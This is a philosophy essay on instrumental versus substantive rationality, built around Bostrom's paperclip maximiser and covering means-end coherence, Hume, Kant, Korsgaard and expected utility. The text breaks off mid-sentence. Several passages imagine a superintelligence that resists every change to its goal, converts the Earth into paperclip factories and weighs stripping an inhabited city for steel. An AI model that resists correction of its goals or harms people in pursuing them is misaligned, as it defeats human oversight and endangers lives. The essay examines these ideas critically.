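# Instrumental and Substantive Rationality: What "Rational" Means When Judging Means and Ends

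## Means, ends and the several meanings of "rational"

People use "rational" in two senses. An agent is instrumentally rational if it pursues its goals well, whatever they are. It has what philosophers often call substantive rationality if it thinks well about everything, including which goals to have. In most human lives the two go together closely enough that nobody needs to ask which one a speaker means. The paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine, is instrumentally rational but not substantively rational.

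The paperclip maximiser is a highly capable agent whose only final end is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It plans brilliantly, learns fast and never miscalculates. One might call it supremely rational, since nobody chooses better means to an end, or not rational at all, since all its thinking has never led it to doubt that paperclips are worth pursuing.

The example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which lists ways in which a superintelligent machine would differ from other technologies. One is that it need not have humanlike motives. It might have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and resist every attempt to change it. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers create such a machine by accident when they make a big mistake in its goal system, and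 it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The choice of paperclips is deliberately dull. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a short reference entry, the goal carries little apparent danger or emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

In his paper, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". He also expects such a machine to beat humans at moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. The maximiser could therefore presumably write a better treatise on the good life than any human has, and still pursue its original goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The superintelligent will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Even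 if such a machine is possible, whether to call it rational is a separate question.

### Ends, means and beliefs

An end is something an agent sets out to achieve, and a final end is one the agent pursues for its own sake. A woman may save money to travel, travel to see her sister, and want to see her sister for no further reason. The maximiser has exactly one final end, whereas people have many. Bostrom remarks that it is often not obvious which of a person's goals ranks highest, or whether any does.

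According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers use "end" sometimes for an action, such as lighting a room, and sometimes for a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. Bostrom's wording of the paperclip example, to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, describes an action, so a machine with that end has to do the work itself. A machine whose end is that as many paperclips as possible exist would hand its wire to a rival that could make more of them. From here on, the machine's end is the state of affairs.

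A means is an action or intention that helps to bring about an end. In everyday speech, means are tools or resources such as steel, money or a press, but philosophers mostly use the word for what the agent does with them. A means can cause the end, as flicking a switch causes the room to light up, or be part of it, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. It can also fulfil a precondition, as registering for a conference does for attending it, or prevent an obstacle, as vaccination prevents an illness that might have kept a pupil from finishing the school year. An action needs only some chance of helping to count as a means. On this broad definition, almost everything the maximiser does in a day is a means, including digging ore, studying metallurgy and being polite to the mine inspector.

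Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to whatever ends one has. Nearly everyone agrees that it is an important part of practical rationality, the kind that governs action and intention. Philosophers disagree about whether it is the whole of practical rationality, a view they associate with David Hume. Acting morally might sometimes fail to serve a person's ends, and if this view is right, that person would not be irrational to refuse.

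Choosing means well also requires beliefs, which have their own standard. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines both standards in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009), an essay on the website LessWrong. Epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs", and instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values". Someone who goes to fetch a book from a bookcase that isn't there has failed epistemically, because their mental picture of the room is wrong. Yudkowsky sometimes calls achieving one's values "winning", but cautions that a person's values can include the welfare of other people.

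Probability theory is the mathematical standard for the half of the definition about belief. People sometimes judge that a man called Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. That cannot be right, because every accountant who plays jazz is a jazz player, and likewise P(A) ≥ P(A and B) for any A and B. Decision theory is the mathematical standard for the half about action, and its main rule is to choose whatever has the best expected result by the agent's own preferences. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can do the full calculations for most real problems, so people also need the skill of catching their own biases.

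The word "systematically" belongs in both halves because it excludes luck. In an example from Jon Elster's chapter in *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), a mathematician who reaches a true conclusion by false reasoning has not been rational.

Yudkowsky's definition has two parts, and neither judges the values themselves. It takes them as given, so the maximiser fully satisfies both parts. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who says "the rational thing for me to do is X, but the right thing is Y" is almost certainly using one of the two words in a different sense from his. This is plausible for a person who cares about the child on the railway tracks, since saving the child is one of the things that person wants to achieve. But an onlooker watching the maximiser could reasonably distinguish between the rational thing for it to do and the right thing.

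### Fitting together and having reason

"What would it be rational for this agent to do?" combines two questions. One is what would make the agent's attitudes and actions fit together. The other is what the agent has reason to do, or ought to do, which is usually what people want to know when they deliberate or ask for advice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants, more than anything else, to set off a nuclear war. He intends to do it, and he knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient. If he forms that intention, his end, belief and means fit together perfectly, and no stronger desire pulls against them. A desire-based theory, which ties what people have reason to do to what would best satisfy their strongest intrinsic desires, implies that he ought to form it. A value-based theory, which ties reasons to what is valuable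 independently of anyone's desires, presumably implies that he ought not to. A paperclip maximiser raises the same problem, with paperclips in place of the war and a more capable agent in place of the madman.

The case shows that the man's perfect coherence does not settle what reasons he has. It does not refute desire-based theories, because their defenders can accept the verdict and add that everyone else has excellent reason to stop him.

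Even a sane person can act coherently but against their reasons. Someone who wants health above all, but out of habit intends to smoke, acts coherently with that intention by reaching for the lighter, but against a much stronger desire. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and has a glass of petrol that he believes to be gin and tonic. He should drink it given his beliefs, but not given the facts. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, distinguish two versions of this case. If a barman served the glass in answer to an order for gin and tonic, and it looks and smells right, the man's evidence supports drinking. If the glass was standing in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol, his evidence is against it, whatever he believes. So a reason may depend on the facts, on the evidence or merely on what the agent believes, and writers on rationality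 who misunderstand one another have often had different ones of these in mind.

None of this counts much against the maximiser, because its beliefs are excellent by stipulation and it would not drink the petrol. If something is wrong with it, the fault is in the end it pursues.

Philosophers now say that a person is structurally rational when his attitudes fit together. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of a person who fails at this because he believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. They and others contrast structural rationality with substantive rationality, which in this usage means that the attitudes are reasonable or justified.

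Fogal and Worsnip argue that coherence and responsiveness to reasons are two distinct kinds of rationality. In their example, Tom believes, against all his evidence, that he is Superman, and he believes that Superman can fly. After several failed attempts, he also believes that he cannot fly. This last belief is well supported, but it adds a second mistake because his beliefs now contradict one another. His brother Tim also thinks that he is Superman, and concludes that he can fly. Tim's beliefs fit the evidence less well than Tom's but are more consistent. A single scale of rationality cannot capture both facts. Some philosophers still prefer a single scale, and hold that rationality is only coherence, that it is only responsiveness to reasons, or that the two amount to the same thing.

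Another of their characters, Talia, comes closer to the paperclip maximiser. She intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. The counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes time she could put to much better use, so she lacks sufficient reason to do it, and most people would call her irrational for intending it. If she also knows that she must keep track of how many blades she has counted, but cannot be bothered to, she is incoherent as well as unreasonable.

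The maximiser would never lose count, but it is less clear whether it shares Talia's other failing, the pursuit of a silly end. Counting grass looks silly partly because it keeps Talia from other things she presumably cares about, and a friend could talk her out of it by mentioning them. The maximiser has no other ends to mention, so anyone who wants to call its end irrational has to find the fault in the end itself.

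### The trouble with "substantive"

"Substantive rationality" has other meanings in sociology and economics, one of which is nearly the opposite of what philosophers mean by it.

The German sociologist Max Weber drew two contrasts that later readers have often muddled. The first is between kinds of action. Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, sets aside action from habit and action from feeling, and divides rational action into two types. In *zweckrational* or instrumentally rational action, the actor weighs the end, the means and the side effects, and also compares different possible ends. In *wertrational* or value-rational action, the actor consciously believes in the absolute value of some way of behaving and follows it for its own sake, whatever the prospects of success. Weber's examples are people who do what duty, honour, beauty, a religious call or personal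 loyalty seems to require of them, regardless of the consequences for themselves. He observes that absolute values always look irrational from the instrumental point of view, and that the more absolute the value, the more irrational it looks, because the person devoted to it considers consequences less.

It is not obvious where the maximiser belongs in this scheme. Weber's instrumentally rational actor typically has several ends and trades them off, while the maximiser has one end and never trades it off. According to a translator's note in the English edition, a value-rational actor treats realising the value as the only important consideration, takes efficiency into account when choosing the means, and neither weighs the end against others nor considers what must be given up for it. This description fits the maximiser well, but Weber's own definition excludes it, because value-rational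 action does not depend on success and the maximiser aims only at success.

Weber also distinguishes between the formal and substantive rationality of an economy. An economy is formally rational to the extent that people can and do calculate its business in numbers, most exactly in money. It is substantively rational to the extent that it adequately provides some group of people with goods, judged by a given set of ultimate values, "no matter what they may be". The introduction to the English edition explains why the two conflict. Exact calculation depends on market prices, and production for a market follows what people can pay for, which may be far from what they need. For example, a bakery can keep its accounts in perfect balance while poor people in the same town go without bread.

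Elster warns against confusing this contrast with the earlier one. Individuals act in instrumental or value-rational ways, whereas formal and substantive rationality are properties of institutions such as markets, courts and bureaucracies. A substantively rational institution is also guided by consequences, unlike Weber's value-rational person. These two pairs do not cover all of Weber's uses of "rational", which Stephen Kalberg, in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, sorts into practical, theoretical, substantive and formal.

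Weber's "substantive" rationality is less useful for judging ends than its name suggests, because he explicitly passes no judgement on the values used as standards. The standards he allows include social equality, a hierarchy of class distinctions, and the power of a state, particularly through war. An economy organised for conquest is substantively rational by the last of these if it serves conquest well.

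The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon took the word even further from the philosophers' sense. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he calls behaviour substantively rational when it is suited to achieving given goals within the limits of given conditions. His example is finding the cheapest adequate diet. Given the prices and contents of the available foods, the minimum intakes of protein, vitamins and minerals, and the upper and lower limits on calories, a standard mathematical method will find the answer. The shopper's goal is the only fact about the shopper that affects the result.

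In Simon's terms, behaviour is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Judging the deliberation separately from the choice matters most when the best answer is out of reach. A salesman planning a round trip of twenty towns has about 60 million billion possible routes. He cannot check them all to find the shortest, so he needs a good procedure for finding a decent route. Chess experts work in a similar way. They seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move, they rely on a large memory of familiar patterns, and they stop when a move seems good enough.

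Deliberation can also go wrong even when people appear to be working hard at it. Simon describes an experiment in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence of 70% Xs and 30% Os. Guessing X every time would be right 70% of the time. Most people instead look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, so they are right only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

The paperclip maximiser is a model of substantive rationality by Simon's definition, but a strong candidate for substantive irrationality by Fogal and Worsnip's. From here on, "substantive rationality" means rationality that covers the choice of ends as well as means. This is close to Fogal and Worsnip's sense, but theirs also covers beliefs. They would class Tom's conviction that he is Superman as a substantive failing, whereas this report classes it as an epistemic one.

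### Three definitions of a rational agent

Clarifying the vocabulary does not settle what to say about the maximiser. Yudkowsky warns that defining "rational" to make a favoured answer true only raises the question of why anyone should pay attention to the definition. He recommends rereading his essay with "foozal" in place of "rational" to see whether anything changes. This is a fair test for every side of the dispute, including his own. A definition is useful if it picks out something that matters in how an agent thinks or acts, and the rival definitions pick out different things.

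On the optimal-pursuit definition, an agent is rational to the extent that it chooses what best serves its goals, given its beliefs. Elster describes this definition as the standard one in economics and the social sciences that follow its lead. On the reasons-based definition, a rational agent responds to good reasons, including reasons for and against its ends. On the growth definition, which draws on the philosopher of science Karl Popper, an agent is rational to the extent that it keeps its ideas, including its aims, open to criticism and improvement.

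## What having an end requires of an agent

On any of these definitions, something has gone wrong with a person who intends an end but will not do the one thing he knows it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the philosopher John Broome's case of a guest in a burning hotel who intends to live. He knows that the open window is the only way out, and that he will not get through it unless he intends to. But he sits on the sill, singing happily, until the fire reaches him.

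The guest's beliefs are all true, and nobody would quarrel with his end. What he lacks is means-end coherence, because he intends an end without intending what he believes is necessary for it. Stated exactly, an agent is means-end incoherent at a given moment if all of the following hold:

- he intends to do E;
- he believes that he will do E only if he intends, at that moment, to do M;
- he does not intend to do M.

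The wording is precise because looser versions would count coherent people as incoherent. It mentions intending rather than wanting because someone can coherently want a BMW for years without intending to take the kind of job that would pay for one. It mentions belief because people often don't know what their ends require. A patient who has never heard of the only drug that would cure him isn't incoherent for not intending to take it.

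The agent must also believe that the means is necessary. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska, and knows that a plane would get her there, can coherently refuse to fly if she plans to go by sea. The agent must further believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who knows that she cannot pull a tooth without hurting the patient need not intend the pain, because it will come anyway, but she does need to intend to use her instruments. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, makes the same point with the example of the Queen, who intends to catch a morning plane and must be awake at six to do so. She is getting up at five to feed the corgis, so she will be awake at six whether or not she intends to be.

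Finally, the agent must believe that the intention is necessary now. A new doctoral student knows that she will eventually have to intend to hand in her final paperwork, but she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz has remarked that, given all these conditions, people may seldom be in a position to be incoherent in this way.

Uncertainty also makes this requirement harder to apply. A commuter believes that he will be on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he won't do, but he sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers would say he can rationally keep intending to be on time. Alternatively, he may be able to aim to be on time but not intend it. The requirement leaves out the probabilities needed to weigh small chances properly.

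Most people find the requirement easy to meet, because their ends are loosely defined and can be reached in several ways. It is much stricter for the paperclip maximiser, whose end is to make as many paperclips as possible. Whenever the machine is sure that one plan would yield more paperclips than any other, that plan is necessary for its end. A person who intends only to make some paperclips can choose the second-best factory and stay coherent, but the maximiser can't.

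This holds whether or not the end is good. *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* (Way 2010) gives an example in which you are at a fair, intend to ride the rollercoaster, and believe that you must stand in line to do so. If you do not intend to stand in line, you are irrational, even if you ought not to be at the fair.

### Whether an intention can make murder right

A ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, but he does not yet intend to kill anyone. This makes him incoherent. He would become coherent by intending the murder, but it would be strange to conclude that he ought to intend it.

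Yet this follows from the most obvious way of stating the requirement, which philosophers call the narrow-scope version:

*If you intend the end and believe that intending the means is necessary for it, then you ought to intend the means.*

The ruler meets both conditions, so he ought to intend the murder. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, because the ruler would create an obligation out of nothing but his own plans. Broome, who says he learned the point from the philosopher Michael Bratman, finds it incredible that anyone could do this. An end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful", and adopting it does not give anyone a reason to pursue it.

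Way objects that the requirement becomes too weak if we soften the conclusion to say that the ruler merely has *a* reason to intend the murder, which much stronger reasons outweigh. People constantly leave undone things that they have some reason to do, and usually there is nothing wrong with that, whereas there is definitely something wrong with the guest on the windowsill.

The wide-scope version avoids both problems:

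*You ought to (intend the means, if you intend the end and believe that intending the means is necessary for it).*

With the brackets, "ought" applies to the whole combination of attitudes, so the ruler can satisfy it by giving up his intention to stay in power. Nothing follows about what he ought to do if he keeps that intention. The mistake of thinking otherwise is easier to see with the word "necessarily". Necessarily, if Paul is a bachelor, he is unmarried. But even if Paul is a bachelor, it does not follow that he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married. Broome argues that anyone who moves from the wide-scope version to the narrow one needs a good argument that "ought" and "has reason to" differ from "necessarily" in this respect, and he has not found one.

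Suppose the maximiser becomes convinced that there will be as many paperclips as possible only if it intends to strip an inhabited city of its steel. On the narrow-scope version, it ought to intend this. On the wide-scope version, it ought either to intend this, to drop its end, or to drop its belief about the steel. The wide-scope version doesn't favour dropping the end, because all three responses restore coherence equally well. If the machine ought to spare the city, something other than coherence must explain why, such as the value of the inhabitants' lives.

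Dropping the belief looks like cheating, because a maximiser that gave up a well-supported belief about steel just to become coherent would be epistemically irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* records this as an objection to the wide-scope version, which treats all ways of becoming coherent alike even though they do not seem equally rational. The objection is not very damaging.

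 Means-end coherence is one requirement among several, and a separate requirement to follow the evidence already forbids the machine to fool itself.

### An end that the agent cannot drop

A more serious difficulty arises when the agent cannot give up the end. Suppose the ruler can change neither his intention to stay in power nor his belief that doing so requires the murder. He can then comply with the wide-scope requirement only by intending the murder. It also seems hard to deny that if you ought to do something, you ought to take any step necessary for doing it. It follows that the ruler ought to intend the murder, which is the result philosophers adopted wide scope to avoid.

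Way discusses a smoker who is psychologically unable to give up the intention to smoke, and who therefore seems to have conclusive reason to intend to buy cigarettes. The paperclip maximiser could be a purer case than the smoker or the ruler. If its design prevents its end from changing, and it reasons too well to give up a true belief about steel, then the argument implies that it ought to intend to strip the city.

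Bratman replies that people have reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing oneself, which they have reason to do. An agent who cannot revise an end is not governing himself in that part of his life, so he no longer has this reason to be coherent there, and coherence cannot give him a reason to intend the murder. But the philosopher John Brunero points out that a ruler might not know his intention is unalterable. He could reflect carefully and then decide on the murder, which looks like self-governance.

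Way instead attacks the principle about necessary steps. He argues that the principle is compelling for actions but does not carry over to the reasons that make beliefs and intentions rational, because those reasons concern what the attitude is about and not the benefits of having it. Dark clouds, for example, are a reason to believe that it will rain. Suppose a man could get himself to believe this only by first believing that his late grandmother had predicted it. The clouds would still not be a reason to believe that she had. For Way, the reason to be coherent is the fact that the means is necessary for the end. That fact counts against intending to smoke without intending to buy cigarettes, but it is not a reason to intend to buy them.

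Broome's more drastic option is to stop assuming that people ought to do whatever rationality requires. Grammar, the law and the conventions of shaking hands also require things of people, and one can always ask whether anyone has a reason to comply. Broome used to write "ought" when he meant "rationality requires", which he now calls careless. He is agnostic about whether there is always a reason to be rational. If there isn't, the argument about the ruler lacks the "ought" it needs to start from.

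On this option, rational decisions have nothing essential to do with reasons, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts, and Way thinks that would be very puzzling. Still, the option gives the most natural description of a maximiser that cannot change its end. The machine's only coherent course is to intend to strip the city, but it ought not to intend this.

### Is there any other kind of practical rationality?

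Some philosophers hold that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several things they might mean by this.

They might mean that means-end incoherence is the only way an agent's intentions can fail to fit with her other attitudes, which is hard to believe. A woman who believes she ought to apologise, but refuses to intend to, has attitudes that don't fit together. So does a man who intends to spend Saturday in Paris and also intends to spend it in Rome, knowing he can't do both.

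A reason has to attach to an end before it can pass to a means. So if the claim is about reasons, and all there is to know about them is that they pass from ends to means, there would be no reasons at all. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, concludes that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, because nothing can require people to take the means to their ends unless there are also principles directing them to adopt certain ends.

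A more modest claim is that the reason for an action is always that it helps bring about some desired or valuable state of affairs. Desire-based theorists are committed to this, and some value-based theorists accept it. Others would say that a visitor has reason to keep quiet at a grave because silence shows respect for the dead, whether or not it brings anything about.

The claim can also mean that all deliberation is about means. A person can investigate what she most wants, but there is no further question of whether it is worth wanting. This version matters most for the maximiser because, if it is true, the machine overlooks nothing by never considering whether paperclips are worth pursuing.

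Even a desire-based theory of rationality requires more than taking the means to one's ends. Korsgaard (1999) makes this point in *The Myth of Egoism* against people who think practical rationality is merely instrumental and consists in satisfying one's desires as fully as possible. An addict wants heroin, and he also wants many things that he will lose by taking it. The instrumental principle concerns only how to get what one is after, so it gives him no grounds for preferring the greatest overall satisfaction to the next dose.

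Defenders of the view may reply that the addict does not "really" want the heroin. Korsgaard finds the idea that people's real desires are so well behaved "not only false but hilarious". In one familiar sense the addict obviously does want it. Anyone who denies this is assuming a view about what it is rational to want and hiding it in the word "really". The maximiser does not need such a view because it has no competing ends to rank.

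### Hume on reason and passion

Philosophers usually call the instrumentalist view "Humean", but it is doubtful that David Hume held it. In a famous passage of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He says the same of choosing his own ruin to spare a complete stranger slight discomfort, and of preferring a good that he admits is the lesser one.

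Hume's view seems to put even a paperclip maximiser's goal beyond rational criticism. His argument rests on the narrow idea that reason only discovers truth and falsehood. Beliefs represent the world, so they can be true or false, and reason can correct them. Passions, such as desires and fears, do not represent anything, so they cannot be false and reason cannot correct them. Hume thinks the same is true of intentions and actions.

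Hume holds that when someone chooses means that will not achieve the end, only the mistaken belief behind the choice is unreasonable. He at first seems to say that the choice can be unreasonable too, but he soon takes this back. Suppose a driver intends to get to Memphis and stays on a motorway because he wrongly thinks it goes there. On Hume's view, the belief is unreasonable, but the intention to stay on the motorway is not.

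Many readers therefore think that Hume denied there is any practical reason at all, rather than reducing it to the choice of means. Others dispute this. If the first reading is right, instrumentalists cannot cite Hume in support of their view. Desire-based theorists would say that a man whose strongest desire is to flourish acts unreasonably if he chooses his total ruin, but Hume says that this choice is not unreasonable.

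Hume's view is mistaken as an account of instrumental rationality, because false belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for instrumental irrationality. The hotel guest is irrational but has no false beliefs. The driver has a false belief, but his intentions fit it, so he is not instrumentally irrational.

Korsgaard traces the problem to how Hume identifies a person's ends. In a passage quoted in Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, she says that Hume takes a person's end to be what he wants most, and seems to judge what he wants most by what he does. The guest stays on the windowsill, so on this view staying there must have been his end, and he chose an effective means to it. It follows that nobody could ever violate the instrumental principle.

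That matters because, as Korsgaard argues, a principle that nobody can violate only describes how people behave. An ordinary mistake, such as drinking petrol in the belief that it is gin and tonic, is not a violation, because the action makes sense given what the drinker believes. He only needs to learn what is in the glass, whereas the hotel guest already knows the relevant facts.

Sinhababu defends the Humeans by distinguishing a desire's usual strength from how strongly it motivates at a given moment. Seeing or vividly imagining something can make a desire far more motivating than its usual strength warrants. A man who wants above all to stay sober may drink because the bottle is in front of him, and a Humean can call this irrational because it does not best satisfy his desires at their usual strengths. This answers Korsgaard's objection, but only by abandoning Hume's claim that actions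 cannot be unreasonable.

### Kant and Korsgaard on willing an end

Immanuel Kant thought that rationality requires both taking the means to one's ends and obeying the moral law. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguishes hypothetical from categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative commands an action as a means to something the agent wills. For example, "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test" does not apply to anyone who has no end that the test would serve. A categorical imperative, such as "If someone is drowning nearby, help", applies whatever the agent's ends are.

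Kant thinks that hypothetical imperatives need little explanation. He says that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions". He calls this proposition analytic, meaning that it is true by virtue of its concepts. But if willing an end simply included willing the means, the hotel guest could not have willed to live, since he did not will to go through the window. A better reading is that rationality *requires* anyone who wills an end to will the means he believes necessary. Kant applies this to bad ends as well as good ones. A poisoner who will not take the steps needed to kill his victim is incoherent in the same way as a doctor who will not take those needed to cure a patient.

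Korsgaard argues that people should comply with this requirement because of what it means to will an end. Wanting an end can be a mere inclination, but willing it means committing oneself to bringing it about, or, as she puts it, "to give oneself a law". The hotel guest has therefore broken his own commitment. He can do so and still will the end, because willing requires having the commitment but not always living up to it.

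Korsgaard also argues that people can commit themselves in this way only to ends they regard as good in some sense and think they have reason to pursue. If she is right, instrumental rationality already involves a judgement about ends. A maximiser that steers towards paperclips without regarding them as worth pursuing would not, strictly speaking, will anything. If it did regard them as worth pursuing, it would have made a judgement, and one could ask whether that judgement was correct.

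The main objection to Korsgaard's account is that people often pursue ends they think worthless. Consider a gambler who sees nothing good in another night at the casino but goes anyway. He plans it well, hiding money from his family and inventing a meeting to explain his absence. If he intended to gamble but did not intend to bring the money he knew he needed, he would be incoherent, as anyone would. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, calls this kind of planning skill "cleverness" and argues against treating every choice as an endorsement. Korsgaard's account does not explain why the requirement applies to the gambler, because he never endorsed his end.

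She also argues that someone who always gave in to timidity, idleness or depression would never really will anything. One impulse after another would move her, and there would be no agent over and above those impulses. This may well be true of constant failure, but it does not explain what is wrong with a single lapse, which is all the hotel guest example requires.

We can also imagine a maximiser more like the gambler, one that has concluded that paperclips are worthless but still pursues them, taking all the right means. If it also believed that it ought to stop, it would be incoherent after all, but not because it failed to take the means to its end.

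### The tortoise who would not take the means

Instrumentalists have drawn another argument from an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll. Carroll's Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises forever. The Tortoise lacks the willingness to move from premises to a conclusion, and no extra premise can supply that.

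We can imagine a practical tortoise who intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary for it, but does not intend the means, because she refuses to apply instrumental rationality to her ends. Adopting a further end, to do whatever instrumental rationality requires, would not help, because she would not take the means to that end either. For the same reason, an engineer could not make an incoherent machine coherent just by adding "take the necessary means" to its list of goals, because the machine would also have to act on those goals.

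The philosopher Peter Railton uses this regress to answer a sceptic who asks why she should be practically rational. If she is asking whether rationality would serve her ends, she is already relying on instrumental rationality. The regress also shows that she cannot treat it as one more end to keep or discard. But she might think of it as an ability and still ask why she should use it.

The philosopher James Dreier draws a bolder conclusion. Ordinarily, we can give someone a reason to do something by pointing out that it would serve one of her ends, but this cannot work with the practical tortoise. Dreier infers that nobody can be receptive to reasons at all without accepting instrumental rationality, and that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

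The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A person must be able to read to learn from a cookbook, but the recipes are not about reading. Similarly, an agent may need to be good at connecting means with ends to act on any reason, even if some of her reasons have nothing to do with the ends she happens to have. The maximiser is superb at connecting means with ends, but that does not settle whether it has a reason to spare the city.

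The original puzzle is also a problem for Dreier. The Tortoise cannot be argued into a belief, but few people would conclude that the only reasons for belief are those that a willing reasoner could infer from what he already accepts. If the available evidence shows that the two sides of the triangle are equal, that evidence may be reason enough to believe they are, even for a tortoise who refuses to draw the conclusion.

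## Choosing the best means: expected utility and the value of learning

Means-end coherence only applies when an agent believes that one particular means is necessary. More often several would do, each with its own chance of success, and the agent has to pick one. The optimal-pursuit definition covers this choice too, and decision theorists have turned it into a procedure:

1. List the actions open to the agent.
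2. List the states of the world that would affect how the actions turn out, and give each state a probability.
3. Score every possible outcome with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how strongly the agent prefers it.
4. For each action, multiply the score of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results.
5. Choose an action with the highest total.

The total is the action's expected utility. If S₁ to Sₘ are the possible states, and u(A, S) is the utility of the outcome that action A has in state S, then:

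EU(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂) + … + P(Sₘ) × u(A, Sₘ)

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma applies the formula to someone deciding whether to live on a boat in the Caribbean for a year. A year on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200, a year on a leaky one 20, and a year at home 100. If the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, sailing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the utility of staying at home. These utilities depend on the sailor's own preferences. Someone who dreaded storms more would assign the leaky boat a lower utility, and if it were low enough, the formula would favor staying at home.

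Suppose the paperclip maximiser can use a batch of wire in two ways. Method A is certain to make 100 paperclips. Method B makes 200 if it works and none if it fails, and the machine believes it has a 0.4 probability of working. If the machine's utility is the number of paperclips made, A has an expected utility of 100 and B has an expected utility of 0.4 × 200 = 80, so the machine chooses A. Even if B would have worked, the choice is rational by this definition, which judges a choice by what the agent believed when making it.

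Wanting as many paperclips as possible doesn't quite settle how to gamble. Suppose B's chance of working were 0.6. A machine that counts paperclips would now choose B, because it expects 120 paperclips from B and 100 from A. A more cautious machine might score each outcome by the square root of the number of paperclips. It would also always prefer more paperclips to fewer, but it would choose A, because A's expected score is 10 and B's is about 8.5. Both machines can fairly be said to want as many paperclips as possible. The examples from here on assume a machine that counts paperclips.

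### What the theorems prove

The reason to multiply and add in this way is not obvious. The usual justification comes from theorems that start with an agent's preferences and derive the numbers from them.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known method for measuring the strength of preferences, which uses lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strongly, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind whether she gets the lottery or Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in utility. That is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

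The theorem requires the agent's preferences to satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness:* given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity:* if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence:* if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each is only a prize in a lottery, with the same chance of winning it and the same alternative prize C.

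Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, but in real decisions they rarely are. A mountaineer deciding whether to go for the summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she must still judge whether they apply today. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well. If someone would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, they presumably think heads is more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among actions satisfy his axioms, those preferences determine a single set of probabilities and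 an accompanying utility function.

The result is powerful, but Savage had to assume that people have preferences about some very odd actions. One leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Another, mentioned by Thoma, makes the person who takes it very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

The usual argument that rationality requires transitivity, one of the axioms, is that anyone who violates it can end up worse off by her own standards. Suppose a machine prefers copper wire to brass, steel to copper, and brass to steel. If it starts with brass, it will swap the brass for copper and the copper for steel, and then give up the steel and one paperclip to get the brass back. It now has the brass it started with but one fewer paperclip, and the same preferences will lead it to repeat the cycle. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

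Completeness is harder to defend. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between looking after his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. However long he thinks about it, he may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, and this hardly seems irrational. An expected-utility maximiser is never in this position, because it measures every option on one scale.

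Many people who think they would accept no risk of death for $10 will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. This makes continuity more plausible than it first looks.

Independence has caused the most argument. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices like the following, in which a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the prize:

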